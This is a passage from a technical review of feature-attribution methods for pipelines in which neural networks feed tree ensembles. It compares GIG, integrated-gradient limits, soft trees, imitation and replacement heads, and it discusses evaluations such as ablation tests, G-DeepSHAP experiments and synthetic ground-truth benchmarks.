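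- *Insensitivity to remote change.* Changing the function away from the line does not change the attributions.
- *Insensitivity to constant variables.* An input with the same value at both ends gets no credit.
- *Reflexivity.* Swapping the baseline and the explained input reverses every sign.

By the theorem, GIG is the only method that satisfies all eight requirements for functions whose jumps lie on surfaces at right angles to an input axis. The requirement about remote change contributes most to this uniqueness because it rules out Shapley values, which depend on the output at mixtures of actual and baseline values. Most of these mixtures are far from the line.

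Someone who wants to know what would happen if only one input returned to its baseline value has no reason to accept that requirement. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, who also helped develop GIG, later wrote that each method's claim to uniqueness usually depends on a slight variation in the axioms and is irrelevant to most applications. They see the choice between methods as a choice of path. Shapley values average over all the paths that change one input at a time, while GIG uses the single straight path. The two agree whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs and products of two inputs.

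Their experiment shows how much the path can matter. They trained a tree-based classifier on 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal, and Shapley values and GIG both gave the two inputs nearly equal credit. They then retrained it with extra points scattered over the whole area, but kept the original 600 as baselines. With 200 extra points, the Shapley values gave the first input up to six times as much credit as the second, while GIG's attributions changed much less.

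Ward and colleagues conclude that the straight line is usually safer because it stays closer to the data. However, the extra points did change what the classifier computes away from the diagonal, and the Shapley values correctly reflect this. With photographs, the straight line also leaves the data, since its midpoint is a blend of two pictures.

### What the experiments with GIG covered

Merrill and colleagues first tested GIG on artificial data with two informative inputs. They added a third input and trained an XGBoost model on each of three versions of it: pure noise, an equal mixture of noise and the correct answer, and the correct answer itself. GIG gave the third input no credit in the first case, some in the second and all of it in the third. In another test, an XGBoost model classified points by which of two overlapping ovals they came from. GIG's attributions formed clearer groups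 than TreeSHAP's, with one group for each oval and one for the overlap.

The last test used real data on forest cover. The researchers trained a forest of 100 trees and a neural network, then four models that combined their outputs, including versions with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. GIG produced attributions for all of them, and the order of the inputs changed when the scores were converted to ranks. The researchers had no known correct attributions for comparison, so the test shows only that GIG can handle such combinations. In all the experiments, the trees split on raw inputs, and any neural network was placed beside or after the trees.

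### When the network comes first

Merrill and colleagues claim that no other method divides credit correctly for every model that combines smooth parts with parts that jump. Whether the theorem supports this claim depends on the order of the stages. When trees split on raw inputs, each jump happens where a single input crosses a threshold, and a continuous network placed after the trees does not move these boundaries. But when a network feeds the trees, a jump happens where a learned feature crosses a threshold, and this boundary can have any direction and shape. In the running example, the test "$h_1 > 0.5$" gives the slanted boundary $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$. A real extractor produces curved boundaries in thousands of dimensions.

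The paper states that its proof does "not extend to the case of hyperplanes not orthogonal to a given axis". The proof does not extend to curved surfaces either, so the theorem does not cover the most common kind of composed model.

When the boundary is slanted, there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a jump between the inputs. Approximating the boundary with a fine staircase doesn't resolve this. However small the steps are, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) may cross a vertical edge, which gives all the credit to $x_1$, or a horizontal edge, which gives it all to $x_2$, or it may meet a corner. Merrill and colleagues warn that different approximations of a jump lead to different credit. For smooth boundaries they suggest assigning credit "along the normal", the direction at right angles to the surface, but they give no formula or proof.

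### A limit for slanted and curved boundaries

One natural choice is to smooth the threshold slightly, apply ordinary integrated gradients, and take the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. The following calculation is our own.

Suppose the output changes by $J$ where a learned feature $h(x)$ rises past $t$. Let $s$ be a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logistic function, and replace the jump with

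$$f_\varepsilon(x) = J\,s\!\left(\frac{h(x)-t}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Write $\Delta x_i$ for the change in input $i$ between the baseline and the explained input. Integrated gradients gives it

$$\phi_i = \Delta x_i \int_0^1 \frac{J}{\varepsilon}\,s'\!\left(\frac{h-t}{\varepsilon}\right)\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $s'/\varepsilon$ becomes a narrow spike at the crossing point. The area under the spike is 1 if one measures along $h$. The integral runs along $\alpha$ instead, so one has to divide by the rate at which $h$ changes along the line, $\sum_k \Delta x_k\,\partial h/\partial x_k$. In the limit,

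$$\phi_i = J\,\frac{\Delta x_i\,\dfrac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}}{\sum_k \Delta x_k\,\dfrac{\partial h}{\partial x_k}},$$

with all derivatives taken at the crossing point. If $h$ falls past the threshold, the same formula holds with $J$ as the resulting change in output. Each input's share of the jump is its share of the movement of $h$ at the moment of crossing, and the shares add up to $J$. If $h$ is a single raw input, the formula gives that input the whole jump, as GIG does.

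The result differs from a literal reading of "along the normal", which would split credit in proportion to the normal's components. Suppose $h = x_1 + x_2$, and $x_1$ rises by 3 while $x_2$ rises by 1. The normal has equal components, so the literal reading would give each input half the credit, while the limit gives ¾ to $x_1$ and ¼ to $x_2$. The literal reading could also give credit to an input that does not change, which would break one of GIG's axioms.

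In the running example, the output jumps at $\alpha = 0.75$, where $h_1$ passes 0.5. The derivatives of $h_1$ with respect to the three inputs at that point are 1, 1 and 0, so the attributions are ½, ½ and 0.

The third input gets nothing, although the output cannot reach 1 without it. Its condition was simply met earlier on the line. Moving the tree's threshold on $h_2$ changes this completely:

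| Threshold on $h_2$ | What crosses when the output jumps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $h_1$, at $\alpha = 0.75$ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 0.75 | $h_1$ and $h_2$, at $\alpha = 0.75$ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| 0.8 | $h_2$, at $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, we used GIG's Shapley weights to divide the jump between the two features, then applied the formula. The result happens to match that of the stage-by-stage method. The end-to-end Shapley values are ⅓ each in all three rows, because each of the eight combinations of 0 and 1 gives the same output whichever threshold the tree uses.

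For a single crossing, the limit has an advantage over stage-by-stage attribution because its attributions depend on where the composed model jumps, not on how an engineer built it. Replacing $h$ with $2h$, or with any other smooth function with the same boundary, multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the attributions don't change. Mixing the learned features and unmixing them again also leaves ½, ½ and 0 unchanged, although it could give $x_3$ almost any stage-by-stage attribution.

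### Computing the limit, and where it fails

An exact calculation needs a backward pass through the extractor for every threshold crossing, and a large ensemble can have thousands of them on one line. Applying the stage-by-stage rule to short steps gives an approximation. For example, one can cut the line into 300 steps and run TreeSHAP between the learned features at the two ends of each step. One then divides each feature's credit by its change and passes the result back with the extractor's gradient. If only one feature crosses a threshold during a step, TreeSHAP gives it the whole jump, so the approximation approaches the limit as the steps get shorter.

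If a backward pass takes as long as two runs of the extractor, this is equivalent to 900 runs per baseline. With 100 baselines and 10 milliseconds per run, that takes 15 minutes, about the same as permutation sampling for 784 pixels with one order per baseline. The limit is therefore no faster, but it avoids the sampling error from random orders.

The formula is unreliable when its denominator is close to zero, which happens when the line meets the boundary at a very shallow angle. In the earlier example of near cancellation, for instance, $h$ changes at a rate of only 0.01, and the limit gives the same attributions of 100 and −99 as the stage-by-stage method. If the line touches the boundary without crossing it, the fraction is undefined.

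The learned feature must also have a derivative at the crossing point. A threshold of exactly 0 on a ReLU output fails this condition because the slope changes there from 0 to a positive number. When several features cross their thresholds together, the Shapley weights are a reasonable choice, but no theorem establishes them as the only choice for curved boundaries.

### Building attributions from boxes

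Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, avoid both gradients and the line. They start with a simple model that outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In two dimensions, an input gets credit if its value lies within the box's range for that input, and the credit equals the width of the box in the other direction. This is because when the box covers nearly the whole range of $x_2$, the condition on $x_1$ mainly determines the output. They then write a general model as a sum of these box models over many small boxes, each multiplied by the general model's output there, and add up the credits.

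As the boxes shrink, the sum becomes an integral. With the rule just described, the attribution of $x_1$ is its partial dependence, which is the model's average output when $x_1$ keeps its actual value and the other inputs vary evenly over their whole range. Other rules for a single box give other averages, so choosing an attribution method means choosing which regions of the input space to weight.

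The framework still requires respect for sums but drops efficiency, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider too restrictive. In the running example, with each input ranging from 0 to 1, the attributions are ¼ for $x_1$, ¼ for $x_2$ and ⅛ for $x_3$. These add up to ⅝, although the output rises by 1. The input $x_3$ gets the least because fixing it at 1 still leaves a strict condition, that $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5.

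The main theorem covers continuous models, and a corollary extends it to trees and random forests, whose regions are already boxes. A network followed by trees is neither continuous nor made of boxes, so neither result covers it. GIG's theorem leaves the same gap, but the practical consequences are milder here because an average over a region still has a definite value when the boundary is slanted, and the average over a staircase of boxes approaches that value as the steps get finer. One can estimate the average by querying the whole pipeline, but for images this means filling all the other pixels with random values.

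### Softening the splits

Instead of taking a limit, one can change the classifier so that ordinary gradients work. A soft tree sends each case down both branches of every split, in proportions that depend on how far the feature is from the threshold. For a learned feature $z_j$ and a threshold $\theta$, the share that goes to the "greater than" branch is

$$s\!\left(\frac{z_j-\theta}{T}\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_j-\theta)/T}}.$$

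The weight of a leaf is the product of the shares along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted sum of its leaf values. The soft tree behaves almost like the original when the temperature $T$ is low, and its output changes gradually with the input when $T$ is high.

Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, applied this to already trained tree ensembles. They looked for the smallest change to a case that would alter its prediction, such as the increase in income that would turn a refused loan into an approved one. They used the soft version only to guide this search, and the original trees still made the predictions.

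An attribution from a soft tree describes the soft tree. We computed integrated gradients for the running example at three temperatures:

| $T$ | Output at baseline | Output at explained input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At $T = 0.5$, the third input appears to matter most, but the soft model's output rises by less than half as much as the real model's. At $T = 0.02$, the two models agree and the attributions match the limit. At a much lower temperature, such as $T = 0.001$, nearly all of the rise takes place within a few thousandths of the line's length, so a program that checks 300 evenly spaced points can miss most of it. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output shows whether this has happened. Learned features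 have different scales, so a single temperature makes sense only after rescaling them.

Lucic and colleagues found that the soft and original models predicted the same class in 70% to about 95% of cases, across four datasets and three kinds of tree model. They chose the temperature to find the closest alternative cases, not to maximise agreement, so a steeper version could agree more often. But a model that disagrees with the original on 30% of cases cannot explain it. A useful check is to compare the two models' numerical outputs, not only their predicted classes, on held-out cases and at points along the lines that the gradients follow.

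### Training a network to imitate the trees

Another approach ignores the trees' structure and trains a small network to reproduce their output. This network takes the learned features as inputs and the trees' scores as targets, so the training cases need no labels. Attaching it to the feature extractor gives a single network to which integrated gradients and DeepLIFT apply unchanged, but the attributions then explain the small network rather than the trees.

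An exact neural-network imitation of the trees would be useless for this purpose because it would compute the same function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Gradient Boosted Decision Tree Neural Network* (Saberian, Delgado and Raimond, 2019) shows how to rewrite any tree ensemble as such a network. The first step applies every threshold in the trees and outputs the results as zeros and ones. Each hidden unit then represents one leaf and switches on only if every test on the path to that leaf succeeds. The last layer adds up the leaf values.

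They then train a looser version, called Hammock, directly on labelled data. Its accuracy was within 0.025 of XGBoost's on six of seven datasets, and on the seventh it was 0.943 against XGBoost's 0.642. But Hammock sorts each input into bins before the first layer, so a small change in an input usually leaves it in the same bin, and the gradient is again zero.

Similar accuracy also does not show that two models agree. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on up to 10% of cases. Even when the outputs agree closely, gradient methods can give wrong attributions. Suppose the imitation contains an error of $0.01\sin(1000(z_1 - z_2))$, which never changes the output by more than 0.01. On a line along which $z_1$ and $z_2$ both rise from 0 to 1, this error adds 10 to the attribution of $z_1$ and subtracts 10 from that of $z_2$. The total stays correct, so checking the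 sum would not reveal the problem. Shapley values would change by at most 0.02, since they depend only on outputs.

Real errors are rarely so extreme, but one can check for them in a few cases by grouping the raw inputs into regions and computing end-to-end Shapley values for both the original pipeline and the imitation. If the two sets of values agree but the imitation's gradient attributions are very different, the difference comes from the gradient method or from small ripples in the imitation, not from the original model.

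### Replacing the trees

The remaining option is to train a new classifier (often called a head) on the same learned features and labels, without using the trees. The head can be a linear model or a small network. If it also makes the decisions, the explanation describes the system in use, and the head does not need to agree with the old trees. If the trees stay in service, the head is a different model for the same task, and it needs the same checks as an imitation.

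How much accuracy one loses depends on whether the trees were adding any. Minixhofer, Gritta and Iacobacci (2021), in *Enhancing Transformers with Gradient Boosted Decision Trees for NLI Fine-Tuning*, tested this on five tasks that involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the language model RoBERTa with an ordinary neural head, then replaced the head with boosted trees. The trees did better than the neural head on only one of the five development sets. The researchers also proposed FreeGBDT, which trains the trees on the feature vectors from all ten of the network's passes through the training data and so gives them ten times as many examples. FreeGBDT beat the neural head on four of the five tasks. The improvement was statistically significant but small, averaging about 0.2 percentage points on the test sets of those four tasks.

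Two comparisons used frozen extractors. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) combined five image networks with five text networks and trained logistic regression, XGBoost and random forests on the features, using three datasets of news items with pictures. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) trained a network to predict bank customers' next transactions, then used the network's features to predict which products they would buy. Its boosted trees came from CatBoost, a program similar to XGBoost.

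| Comparison | Linear or neural head | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Minixhofer and colleagues, mean accuracy on five development sets | 83.5% | 83.2% (FreeGBDT: 83.7%) |
| Sharma and Patil, mean accuracy | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| Sharma and Patil, mean AUC | 0.833 | 0.841 |
| Burakov, mean AUC | 0.788 | 0.775 |

None of the differences is larger than 1.3 percentage points, and they do not all favour the same method. In Sharma and Patil's study, XGBoost was ahead on two datasets and logistic regression on the third. Only the difference in AUC was statistically significant. Random forests did worst on every dataset. Burakov's CatBoost model did much worse, with an AUC of 0.700, when it received the features as a single embedding instead of as separate columns. These results, and the text detector in which logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on named features, suggest that a linear head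 is often an adequate substitute for trees when all the inputs are learned features. Networks trained on large datasets tend to arrange information so that a weighted sum can use it.

For the same reason, a larger head is not necessarily better. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trained several heads on frozen features from TabPFNv2, a pretrained network for tables. A linear head reached an average accuracy of 0.719 on ten datasets, while neural heads with one to four hidden layers reached between 0.587 and 0.695. The experiment used a single random seed and did not include trees.

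Pretrained networks for tables can also serve as heads. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) predicted properties of molecules from standard chemical descriptors, with only 60 labelled molecules per task. Replacing a conventional head with a pretrained one raised the share of variance explained from 0.65 to 0.86 for the energy of dissolving in water, and from 0.57 to 0.64 for solubility. The conventional heads they tried included linear models, small networks and XGBoost. The descriptors came from fixed formulas, not a neural extractor, so the gains may differ for learned features. Gradients can in principle pass through a pretrained head because it is a neural network, but any step that sorts or bins its inputs would block them.

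Using trees is easier to justify when the data also include ordinary columns. In Burakov's study, CatBoost reached an AUC of about 0.81 with 114 hand-designed columns, such as transaction counts and amounts, compared with 0.79 for the learned features. Adding the learned features to those columns did not help and sometimes made the predictions worse. Combining the rankings of two separate models, one for each kind of input, raised the AUC by 0.014 to 0.017, although part of that gain came from customer profiles and simple event counts that Burakov had added to the learned features.

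Keeping the models separate also makes the result easier to explain. If the final score is the sum of their log-odds, TreeSHAP can attribute the trees' part to the columns and integrated gradients can attribute the network's part to the raw events, and the two sets of attributions add up to the total change. Burakov averaged ranks instead, which adds another nonlinear step after the trees. If the hand-made columns are treated as inputs and the ranks come from a continuous curve, the trees still split only on inputs, and GIG's theorem covers the whole model.

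## What tests of these explanations have found

One can calculate every attribution by hand for a model with three inputs and see where the methods disagree, but exact values are impractical to compute for an image with hundreds of pixels. Researchers therefore usually have nothing to compare an explanation with. Most use an ablation test instead, in which they replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes.

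### How an ablation test works

The version that Chen and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for every case in a test group.
2. Choose a fill-in value for each input, such as its average over the baseline cases.
3. In each case, replace the input that has the largest positive attribution with its fill-in value, then the input with the next largest, and so on.
4. After each replacement, average the model's output over all the cases.

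For $n$ cases, this gives the curve

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_j^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $x_j^{(k)}$ is case $j$ after $k$ replacements. (The formula in the paper keeps the top $k$ inputs and replaces the others, which is the opposite of what its text describes.) If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply at first and then levels off. A separate run replaces the inputs with the most negative attributions, and the output should then rise.

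The curve depends on the order of the attributions but not on their size. In the running example, the end-to-end Shapley values were ⅓ each, the stage-by-stage attributions were ¼, ¼ and ½, and the limit of integrated gradients gave ½, ½ and 0. Replacing any one input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, where it stays as more inputs are replaced. All three explanations therefore get the same score, although the share of the credit they give $x_3$ ranges from 0 to ½.

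Changing the fill-in values can break this tie in either direction. The table shows the output after zero, one, two and three replacements, by our own calculation:

| Fill-in for $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $x_3$ first (stage by stage) | $x_1$ and $x_2$ first (limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

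Averages like these are common. For example, an input that is 1 in 60% of the baseline cases and 0 in the rest averages 0.6, a value no real case has. The limit does better with the second row's fill-in, and the stage-by-stage method does better with the third row's.

The test also doesn't measure how close an explanation is to the Shapley values. Suppose a model adds 3 to its output if at least one of two inputs is on, and adds 1 if a third input is on. The exact Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Replacing the top-ranked input changes nothing, because the other input of the pair is still on. If an explanation wrongly ranked the third input first, replacing that input would lower the output by 1, and the explanation would score better after the first replacement. Tests that replace only a few top inputs are the most vulnerable to this problem.

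The test can also favour an explanation that shares its baseline. Chen and colleagues sorted people in a mortality study into eight groups by age and gender, and explained the predictions for 1,137 older men. The explanations used either the general population or the older men as the baseline, and the test replaced values with the older men's averages. The explanations that used older men as the baseline did much better. Part of this result follows from the set-up, because every man in the group already has the group's value for gender. Replacing that value has no effect, so an explanation that ranks gender highly does worse on the test. Using the older men's averages suits the researchers' question, which was what distinguishes these men from other older men. The result does not show that the explanations based on the general population are wrong for a question about the whole population.

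None of these tests involves a human reader. Chen and colleagues point out that a method that described a model's behaviour perfectly would probably be too complex for people to understand. A heatmap can also do well in an ablation test and still mislead a doctor about what the model responds to.

### Handwritten zeros

Chen and colleagues tested G-DeepSHAP, their stage-by-stage method, on a neural network that feeds boosted trees. They first trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, a layer of 100 units, and an output for each of the ten digits. They then removed the output layer and trained boosted trees on the 100 learned features to tell zeros from other digits.

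The accuracy was 0.998, but always answering "not a zero" would reach 0.90, because about nine in ten of the images are not zeros. Trees trained on the extractor's features were much more accurate than the same number of trees trained on raw pixels, so the extractor did contribute something.

The researchers compared G-DeepSHAP with IME, KernelSHAP and LIME, three model-agnostic methods that query the whole pipeline. All four methods used the same 100 random images as baselines, and the model-agnostic methods could each use 100,000 samples. For the ablation test, the researchers replaced the top 10% of pixels, about 78 of the 784, with their average over the baseline images. They did this for 20 random sets of five images, each set including at least one zero.

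G-DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as the model-agnostic methods, of which KernelSHAP was the fastest. Chen and colleagues report that G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME in the ablation test, and about as well as IME, for both positive and negative pixels. The heatmaps from G-DeepSHAP and IME also looked alike, with both the strokes of a zero and its empty centre counting towards the prediction. LIME's heatmaps showed the shape of the digit but also gave credit to the area around it.

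The speed advantage depends on how many samples the model-agnostic methods use. With 10,000 samples instead of 100,000, they would have taken roughly a tenth of the time, closing most of the gap, but their sampling errors would have been about three times as large. Testing several sample counts would show how much accuracy each method gives for the same computing time, but this comparison used only one.

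KernelSHAP's poor result is also hard to interpret. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as IME, so the difference must come from the estimation. Chen and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP's heatmaps may have differed from the others for some digits because of the software's default regularisation, which simplifies the explanation by selecting inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* turns regularisation off because it can set attributions to exactly zero. KernelSHAP might have done better without it.

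The tie with IME does not show that G-DeepSHAP's bias is small, because IME's own estimates can be very noisy with few samples per pixel. If its 100,000 samples were pipeline runs spread evenly over the pixels, each pixel received only about 64 comparisons. The similar heatmaps are better evidence. IME's errors are random and G-DeepSHAP's are systematic, so the two methods would be unlikely to produce similar heatmaps unless both were detecting real effects.

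The experiment covers one easy task. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, and a zero has a simple shape that few other digits share. If the researchers redrew each set of five images until it contained a zero, the sets averaged about 1.2 zeros, so most of the tested images were other digits. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of images, but not how much the results would change with a newly trained network or different trees. The fill-in image, an average of 100 digits, is a grey blur unlike anything in the training data.

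The test shows that stage-by-stage attribution can rank pixels sensibly and quickly in a real pipeline of this kind. It is a weak guide to chest X-rays, where the extractor is far larger and the relevant area may be a small part of the image. The test also could not have detected attributions that were far too large if they were in the right order.

Some evidence about the network half of the method comes from earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues. Sixt and colleagues found that many methods that pass credit backwards give results that do not depend on the parameters of the later layers. DeepLIFT, which G-DeepSHAP uses for the network, was an exception. In a composed model the trees come last, so a method whose results did not depend on them would produce the same heatmap whatever they had learned.

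### Explaining errors

A second experiment applied the same method to boosted trees followed by a loss function. Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model's losses for 1,000 people, then replaced inputs according to either the loss attributions or the ordinary output attributions. Replacing the inputs that raised the loss, according to the loss attributions, lowered the average loss. Using the output attributions could not do this, because an input that raises the predicted risk improves the prediction for people who die and worsens it for people who survive.

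In this experiment, G-DeepSHAP was about a hundred times as fast as the three model-agnostic methods. It had the best result for the inputs that reduced the loss and was close to the best for those that increased it. But the second stage had only one input, so there was no credit to divide between learned features.

### A simulated lender

For the lending experiment, Chen and colleagues used anonymised applications for home equity credit, which is borrowing against the value of a house. The aim is to predict whether the applicant will repay within two years. They divided the 22 inputs among three models:

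| Model | Type | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | 100 boosted trees | 3, such as the age of the oldest account |
| Credit score | Neural network with two hidden layers | 9, such as months since the last missed payment |
| Bank's model | 100 boosted trees | Both scores and the other 10 inputs |

The bank's model had an AUC of 0.681. Both "scores" are simulations that Chen and colleagues trained to predict repayment, the same outcome as the bank's model. A real fraud score predicts something else and comes from other data. The original dataset contained an outside risk estimate, but the researchers removed it because nobody could see how it worked.

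An explanation of the bank's model alone attributes most of the prediction to the fraud and credit scores. It also shows some of the bank's own inputs, such as the share of the credit limit that the applicant is using. Once G-DeepSHAP passes the attribution back to the inputs behind the scores, the important inputs include the age of the applicant's oldest account, from the fraud score, and the time since the last missed payment, from the credit score.

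Chen and colleagues report that the credit score used a *low* number of months since the last missed payment to identify good risks, although a recent missed payment should count against an applicant. A likely explanation is that this dataset uses negative codes, such as −7, for people with no missed payments on record, and a model would treat −7 as a very low number of months. If so, a lender that turned this attribution directly into a reason for refusal could tell applicants something false. The bank-level explanation would not have revealed this problem because it occurs within the credit score.

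For the ablation test, the researchers explained predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 baselines, then replaced the five inputs with the most positive or most negative attributions. KernelSHAP and IME had the best results. G-DeepSHAP did about as well and was several orders of magnitude faster. It also did much better than LIME and was about ten times as fast. KernelSHAP did well here but not on the digits, which would make sense if its problem there was estimating 784 values at once.

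The lending test is a favourable case for stage-by-stage attribution because no raw input feeds more than one of the three models. It is therefore stronger evidence that the method works for chains of separate scores than for networks that feed trees.

### How data preparation changes an explanation

Other studies test how changing the way data enter the model affects the explanation. Hwang and colleagues replaced exact ages with ranges and merged categories of race in American census data, using XGBoost as the model. They used two prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000, with data on 46,144 people in Virginia, and public health insurance cover, with data on 25,524 people.

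The first set of experiments used a new model trained on each version of the data. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of inputs by importance. The income data have only eight features, so the ranking presumably counts each yes-or-no column separately. Where age had been the most important input, it often fell by three to five places. Because the model also changed, some of these shifts may reflect real differences in which inputs the models used.

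The second set avoids that problem by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the data passed to the explainer. For one person, age had an attribution of 0.99 and ranked first. After the researchers divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, the attribution fell to 0.37 and age ranked fifth.

An organisation could hide discrimination through the way it prepares data. Suppose an auditor receives a model and prepared data, and uses SHAP to check whether the model relies on age or race. Hwang and colleagues show that whoever prepares the data can choose ranges or categories that make the protected attribute look unimportant, without retraining the model. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero, because a merged category cannot show a difference between the groups it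 combines.

To check that the altered explanations still fitted the model, the researchers counted how often the attributions added up to the originally predicted class. The attributions did so for at least 88% of people when the researchers altered age and at least 98% when they altered race. The check is lenient because an explanation passes if its total falls on the right side of the decision threshold, however much the total has changed. The researchers recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

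*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* adds a control for random variation. It uses a frozen forest of 200 trees that predicts income from an older census dataset, and replaces each age with the midpoint of its range. The explanations cover 120 people. KernelSHAP and LIME each ran several times on the unchanged data, which showed how much the attributions vary by chance. In the table, a change counts as large if it exceeds 95% of KernelSHAP's chance variation:

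| Age ranges | AUC (0.9138 with exact ages) | Median SHAP change, as a multiple of chance variation | People with a large SHAP change but the same predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.9097 | 59 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 0.9125 | 9.1 | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.9133 | 3.4 | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 0.9121 | 17 | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 0.9125 | 9.9 | 85% |
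| 10, equal numbers of people | 0.9134 | 2.4 | 45% |

The AUC fell by at most about 0.004, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed a problem. But in five of the six versions, the attribution for age changed by more than chance variation for most people.

Chance variation was so small that a change could exceed it and still be too small to matter. With three equal ranges, the median attribution for age changed by 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability, which could alter what someone says about the role of age. With ten equal ranges, it changed by about a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice.

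LIME's attributions for age exceeded their own chance variation in only two of the six versions. This does not make LIME more dependable, because its attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's, and random variation that large could hide a real change. By default, LIME also sorts numerical inputs into ranges itself, which the study had to switch off.

The study also proves what such an explanation describes. Let $q$ be the function that rounds the age, $f$ the frozen model and $B$ the set of baselines. For the same random subsets,

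$$\mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\, x,\, B) = \mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f,\, q(x),\, q(B)).$$

Explaining the pipeline that rounds ages is the same as explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against baselines with rounded ages. With three equal ranges, everyone under about 41 becomes 29.2 years old, so the explanation for a 20-year-old is a correct explanation for a 29.2-year-old with an otherwise identical record. Concealment can therefore work even if SHAP makes no error.

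Neither study uses a learned extractor. The equation holds in both because they change a single attribute, so each switch still controls one thing. The equation fails for a neural extractor. In the running example, its left side corresponds to the end-to-end values of ⅓ for each raw input, while its right side gives ½ to each of two learned features. The studies also do not measure how much attributions would change if a different pretrained network were used.

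### Data with a built-in answer

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) object that explanations can score equally well on tests like ablation and still contradict one another. They build datasets in which they can directly measure how important each part of an input is.

FunnyBirds is a set of computer-drawn birds that Hesse and colleagues created in 2023 for testing explanations. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination of parts determines its class. To measure the importance of the wings, a tester redraws the bird without them, showing the background behind, and records how far the model's output falls. Redrawing avoids the artificial edges and grey patches of ordinary masking. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the model has seen such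 pictures before.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the idea to three other kinds of data. The first consists of black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second turns each silhouette's outline into a series of up to 1,251 distances from its centre. The third is a table with three columns, where the importance of a column is the fall in output when its value drops by one step out of 100. They tested nine methods, and the table shows six of them. A score of 1 means that an explanation distributes importance exactly as the measured answer does:

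| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines | Three columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

The silhouette scores do not show which method is best. For the three gradient-based methods, the standard deviation between images was about 0.43, larger than the scores themselves. On a second measure, which tests whether important places score higher than randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.932 and the three gradient-based methods scored 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. LIME's segments separate the bird from the background, which helps on this measure even if LIME gives credit to the wrong part of the bird.

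The measured answer also favours some methods over others. It comes from removing one part at a time, which is a form of occlusion, so it misses the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. For the three-column data, lowering a value by a hundredth is almost the same as computing a derivative, so the plain gradient's near-perfect score is unsurprising. KernelSHAP compared each value with 0 instead of with a value one step lower, which partly explains its lower score.

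None of the models contains trees. The outline model is the closest to a composed model. It passes the series through thousands of random, not learned, filters and gives the results to a linear classifier, and this linear second stage avoids the main difficulty. KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 on this model probably has more to do with treating every point of the outline as a separate input, and with using a small set of average cases as the background, than with the model's two stages.

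### What a fair test would need

The three-column test would fail on a network followed by trees. A change of one hundredth rarely crosses a threshold in the trees, so the measured importance of nearly every input would be zero. The bird pictures are much more promising because six parts give only $2^6 = 64$ combinations. One could draw a bird in all 64 versions, run the pipeline on each, and calculate exact end-to-end Shapley values for the parts. Both the network and the trees would need training on birds with missing parts.

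Comparing G-DeepSHAP with these values would mean using the empty background as the baseline and summing the pixel attributions in each region. Some disagreement would remain even if the pixel attributions were perfect, because a region's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its pixels' values. A second pipeline with ten to fifteen raw columns would avoid this problem, since computing exact values for all the columns individually takes between 1,024 and 32,768 runs per baseline.

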